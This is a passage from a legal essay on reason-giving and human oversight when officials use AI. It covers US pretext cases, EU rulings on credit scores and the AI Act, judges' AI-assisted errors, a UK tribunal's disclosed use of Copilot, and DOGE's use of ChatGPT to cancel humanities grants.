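The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary at length about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. The Court said this should never have happened and compared him to a judge, whom nobody may question about how he reached a judgment. American law thus requires something close to the fourth view but largely prevents anyone from checking whether the official complied. An officer who signed 22 letters unread would probably violate the first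 *Morgan* decision, but the 1941 decision would make it hard for an applicant to prove it.

The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, decided on 27 June 2019. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, had decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents showed that his own department had worked hard to get this request from the Department of Justice or anyone else willing to make it.

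The Court held that the citizenship question was constitutional and that the evidence before the department supported adding it. But five justices found the decision unlawful because of the reason Ross had given (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Chief Justice Roberts concluded that the reason seemed "contrived". He wrote that agencies have to explain themselves so that courts and the public can scrutinise "genuine justifications for important decisions" (quoted in NWPB, *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*).

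Clarence Thomas, joined by two other justices, objected that the majority was striking down a decision with an adequate stated rationale only because it doubted that the rationale was sincere. His opinion, reported in Route Fifty's *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Contrived’ Defense of Citizenship Question on 2020 Census* (2019), is very nearly the fifth view. The majority rejected as a pretext a reason that would otherwise have been good enough.

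But the exception is narrow. Roberts accepted that agencies commonly have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and courts still need strong evidence of bad faith before they look into an official's thinking. If the officer refused the claim partly because the doctor saw the applicant cook and partly because the agency was over budget, a court would probably accept a letter that mentioned only the cooking. It might reject the letter if documents proved that the budget was the only reason.

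AI may make written evidence of pretext more common. An official who writes a pretext herself may leave no evidence that it is one. But if she asks a language model for a letter refusing a claim before she has opened the file, the agency's server may hold a timestamped record of the request. A court could read that record even if it wouldn't question her about what she was thinking.

### When a score is the decision

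European courts have dealt more directly with scores. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example where a national law authorises such decisions and protects the people affected. Two companies might try to get around the rule by having one calculate a score and the other act on it.

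The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a lender's use of another company's credit score in case C-634/21, which it decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and the lender refused to give her one. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

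The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that a person in her position would otherwise have nobody to ask, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't count as having made a decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every consumer whose score was too low.

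The ruling partly matches the fourth view, because putting an employee's name on a refusal doesn't make it a human decision if the score has effectively settled the matter. It also places the duty to explain on the party that has the knowledge to do so. If an outside supplier scored the benefits claims and officers nearly always followed the score, the supplier could count as the decision-maker under the GDPR, even though nobody had authorised it to decide claims. People who hold the sixth view would want the agency to be answerable as well.

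The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score, and reliance will be hard to measure. Suppose an officer refuses 98 of every 100 people for whom the system advises refusal. We can't tell from that rate alone whether she is following the advice blindly or, like Beth, checking each file and finding that the advice is usually right.

### What the applicant may learn about a score

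The GDPR also gives a person subject to an automated decision a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet, which did the check, had reached this result.

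The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. Giving her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand either. The company could instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it believed an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which would decide how much she could see.

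The Court's standard rules out the complete account of a neural network that Ploug and Holm describe. It allows some lists of factors, since a checked estimate of how one more hospital visit would have changed the applicant's score is the kind of information the Court had in mind. A letter that a second AI system wrote to make the score look reasonable would not meet the standard, however good its arguments, because it doesn't describe the principles that produced the score.

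The right therefore requires a faithful explanation, which people who hold the fifth view think is unnecessary. The applicant learns why he scored 20 per cent, but not why he should lose his support because of that score. The duty to disclose is closer to Lazar's publicity requirement, except that the company owes it to the person whose data it used.

### The overseer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about the human. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, and these include systems that public authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

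- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

This is a good description of someone in charge of an instrument, so Article 14 mostly resembles the third view. It would also suit Lange, who wants users to defer unless they notice warning signs. It doesn't resemble the fourth view, because an officer could understand that the system does badly on rare conditions, know how to overrule it, and still have no idea why this applicant's two rests don't help his claim. Article 14 covers what the system's design must make possible, while Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither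 article sets a minimum time for each file, so the officer with 40 files may have all three and still read only 18 of the files.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can demand an explanation from an organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

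Unlike the rights in the two credit cases, this one doesn't depend on the decision being automated. Even if an officer checks every letter, as Beth does, the applicant must still be able to learn what the system contributed. As people who hold the sixth view would expect, this duty falls on the organisation, not on the officer personally or the company that built the system. But "the main elements of the decision" could mean the considerations the officer acted on or the ones given in the letter, and courts will have to decide which.

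The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as benefits claims. In July the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws, postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and its original date was also August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it may be of little use to an applicant until the rules that define those systems apply.

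### Judges who used AI

Judges have to give reasons too, and in July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew orders containing errors that came partly from the use of AI. Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote that the opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that didn't appear in them. Judge Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

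Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published that October. A law school intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Wingate issued a corrected order that still blocked the law.

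The orders were official, so the AI-assisted text gave the court's reasons until the judges withdrew them. Nobody suggested that the reasons belonged to the intern, the clerk or the software. On the second view, the judges had committed themselves to claims they couldn't defend, and were right to withdraw them. Both judges had procedures for checking drafts, but the drafts went out anyway, so a published judgment doesn't guarantee that a judge has tested its argument. The lawyers caught these errors because they knew the cases and could look up the quotations. A benefits claimant may have no lawyer, and might be able to spot only errors such as an invented remark by his doctor.

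British judge Christopher McNall openly used AI for a ruling on 22 August 2025 in the First-tier Tribunal case *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). Eleven taxpayers were appealing against capital gains tax bills, with about £15 million at stake, and wanted HMRC, the UK tax authority, to hand over letters and other records. The ruling appears to be the first published UK decision of its kind, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*.

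McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides to its members, mainly to summarise the parties' documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He didn't use AI for legal research. He thought the case suited this approach because both sides had argued entirely in writing and he didn't have to judge whether a witness was honest. He noted that judges generally don't have to describe such preparation, but he thought it right to do so here.

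The judge wrote that his name was on the decision, that he was responsible for it, and that the work of weighing the arguments and framing the order had been "entirely mine". He satisfies the second view because he answers for everything in the ruling, and he claims to satisfy the fourth. That claim is credible because he rejected HMRC's argument that the requests were a fishing expedition, gave reasons for doubting its earlier search, and chose a middle course neither side had proposed.

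A summary can be accurate and still omit a point that would have mattered. McNall told readers that he had checked for accuracy, which is not quite the same as checking for important omissions. The parties knew what they had submitted, so they were well placed to notice an omission and could ask for permission to appeal.

The legal test he applied comes from the Upper Tribunal's decision in *Medpro Healthcare v HMRC* (2025), which requires it to be clear "from a fair reading of the decision" that the judge exercised independent judgment. That test worked when it was hard to write a decision that seemed carefully considered without considering the case carefully. A language model can write one for a judge who hasn't thought about the case at all. The test would identify a judge who pasted in one side's arguments, but it might not distinguish Beth from Clara.

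McNall also refused to order disclosure of HMRC's internal documents about whether the tax schemes worked. He wrote that the tribunal had to decide whether the gains were taxable, and that the appeals weren't an inquiry into HMRC's "own internal musings". This applies the fifth view to an agency and is almost the reverse of *Chenery*. It makes sense because a British tax tribunal can decide the liability for itself, so bad reasoning inside HMRC needn't affect the result. British tribunals that hear benefits appeals can also replace the agency's decision with their own. An applicant can therefore get a proper decision on appeal whatever the officer did with the letter, but the officer's decision stands for anyone who doesn't appeal.

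### Whether the agency used AI at all

People can't object to AI's part in a decision if they don't know it had one. Thomas Elsbury, who specialises in tax relief for research and development, noticed that HMRC's letters rejecting claims were strangely uniform and suspected that AI had helped to write them. In December 2023 he made a freedom of information request about HMRC's use of large language models in this work. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) reports that HMRC first confirmed it held relevant information but withheld it on the ground that releasing it could make tax harder to assess or collect.

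HMRC later refused to confirm or deny that it had used AI, arguing that the answer might help fraudulent claimants. The Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, supported HMRC. A different chamber of the First-tier Tribunal overruled both in 2025 and ordered HMRC to say whether it had used AI in deciding to reject claims, and if so when. Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims* reports that the tribunal thought the public interest in transparency outweighed HMRC's objections.

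Officials also copy standard paragraphs, so Elsbury's suspicion was not evidence that HMRC had used AI. The tribunal didn't need to decide whether it had. Its order fits Lazar's publicity requirement, but it also shows that the protection is weak in practice, because Elsbury had to go to a tribunal to get a yes-or-no answer.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the US National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholarship, terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, chose which grants to end. Two staff members, Fox and Cavanaugh, came from the technology industry. They relied heavily on AI to sort the grants into spreadsheets, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*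 (2026). They asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and told it to begin with yes or no and keep its whole answer under 120 characters.

Grantees and scholarly organisations, including the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them without a trial. According to CBS News, she found that DOGE staff had acknowledged flagging grants without examining any of the applications or underlying materials, and that they had used ChatGPT to help produce rationales for ending them. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE's staff had no legal authority to terminate the grants. ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026) quotes her description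 of the mass termination as "without legal effect".

ChatGPT's answers were poor reasons on almost any of the six views. The staff had no track record to justify deferring to it, and nobody had tested it as an instrument for this purpose. They couldn't have defended an answer about an application they hadn't read. Even the fifth view doesn't help them, because whether a project relates "at all" to diversity, as a history of a civil war easily could, has very little bearing on whether it deserves public money.

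The ruling should not be read as forbidding officials to use ChatGPT. McMahon's criticism of how the staff worked supports her conclusions, but the grounds that the reports describe would apply equally to people who had made the same choices without AI. The finding about authority is the clearest example of the sixth view in any of these cases. If the law gave DOGE's staff no power to end a grant, they had no standing to give the reasons for ending it, however carefully they read. The First Amendment finding concerns the reasons themselves. Some considerations cannot lawfully count against a grant, no matter who finds them or how well a letter presents them.

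McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but didn't require it to pay the money immediately. If the only fault had been that nobody read the applications, the NEH's own staff could have read them and decided again, as the SEC did after 1943. But the terminations also had constitutional faults, which the staff couldn't fix by reading the applications and then ending the same grants for the same reasons.
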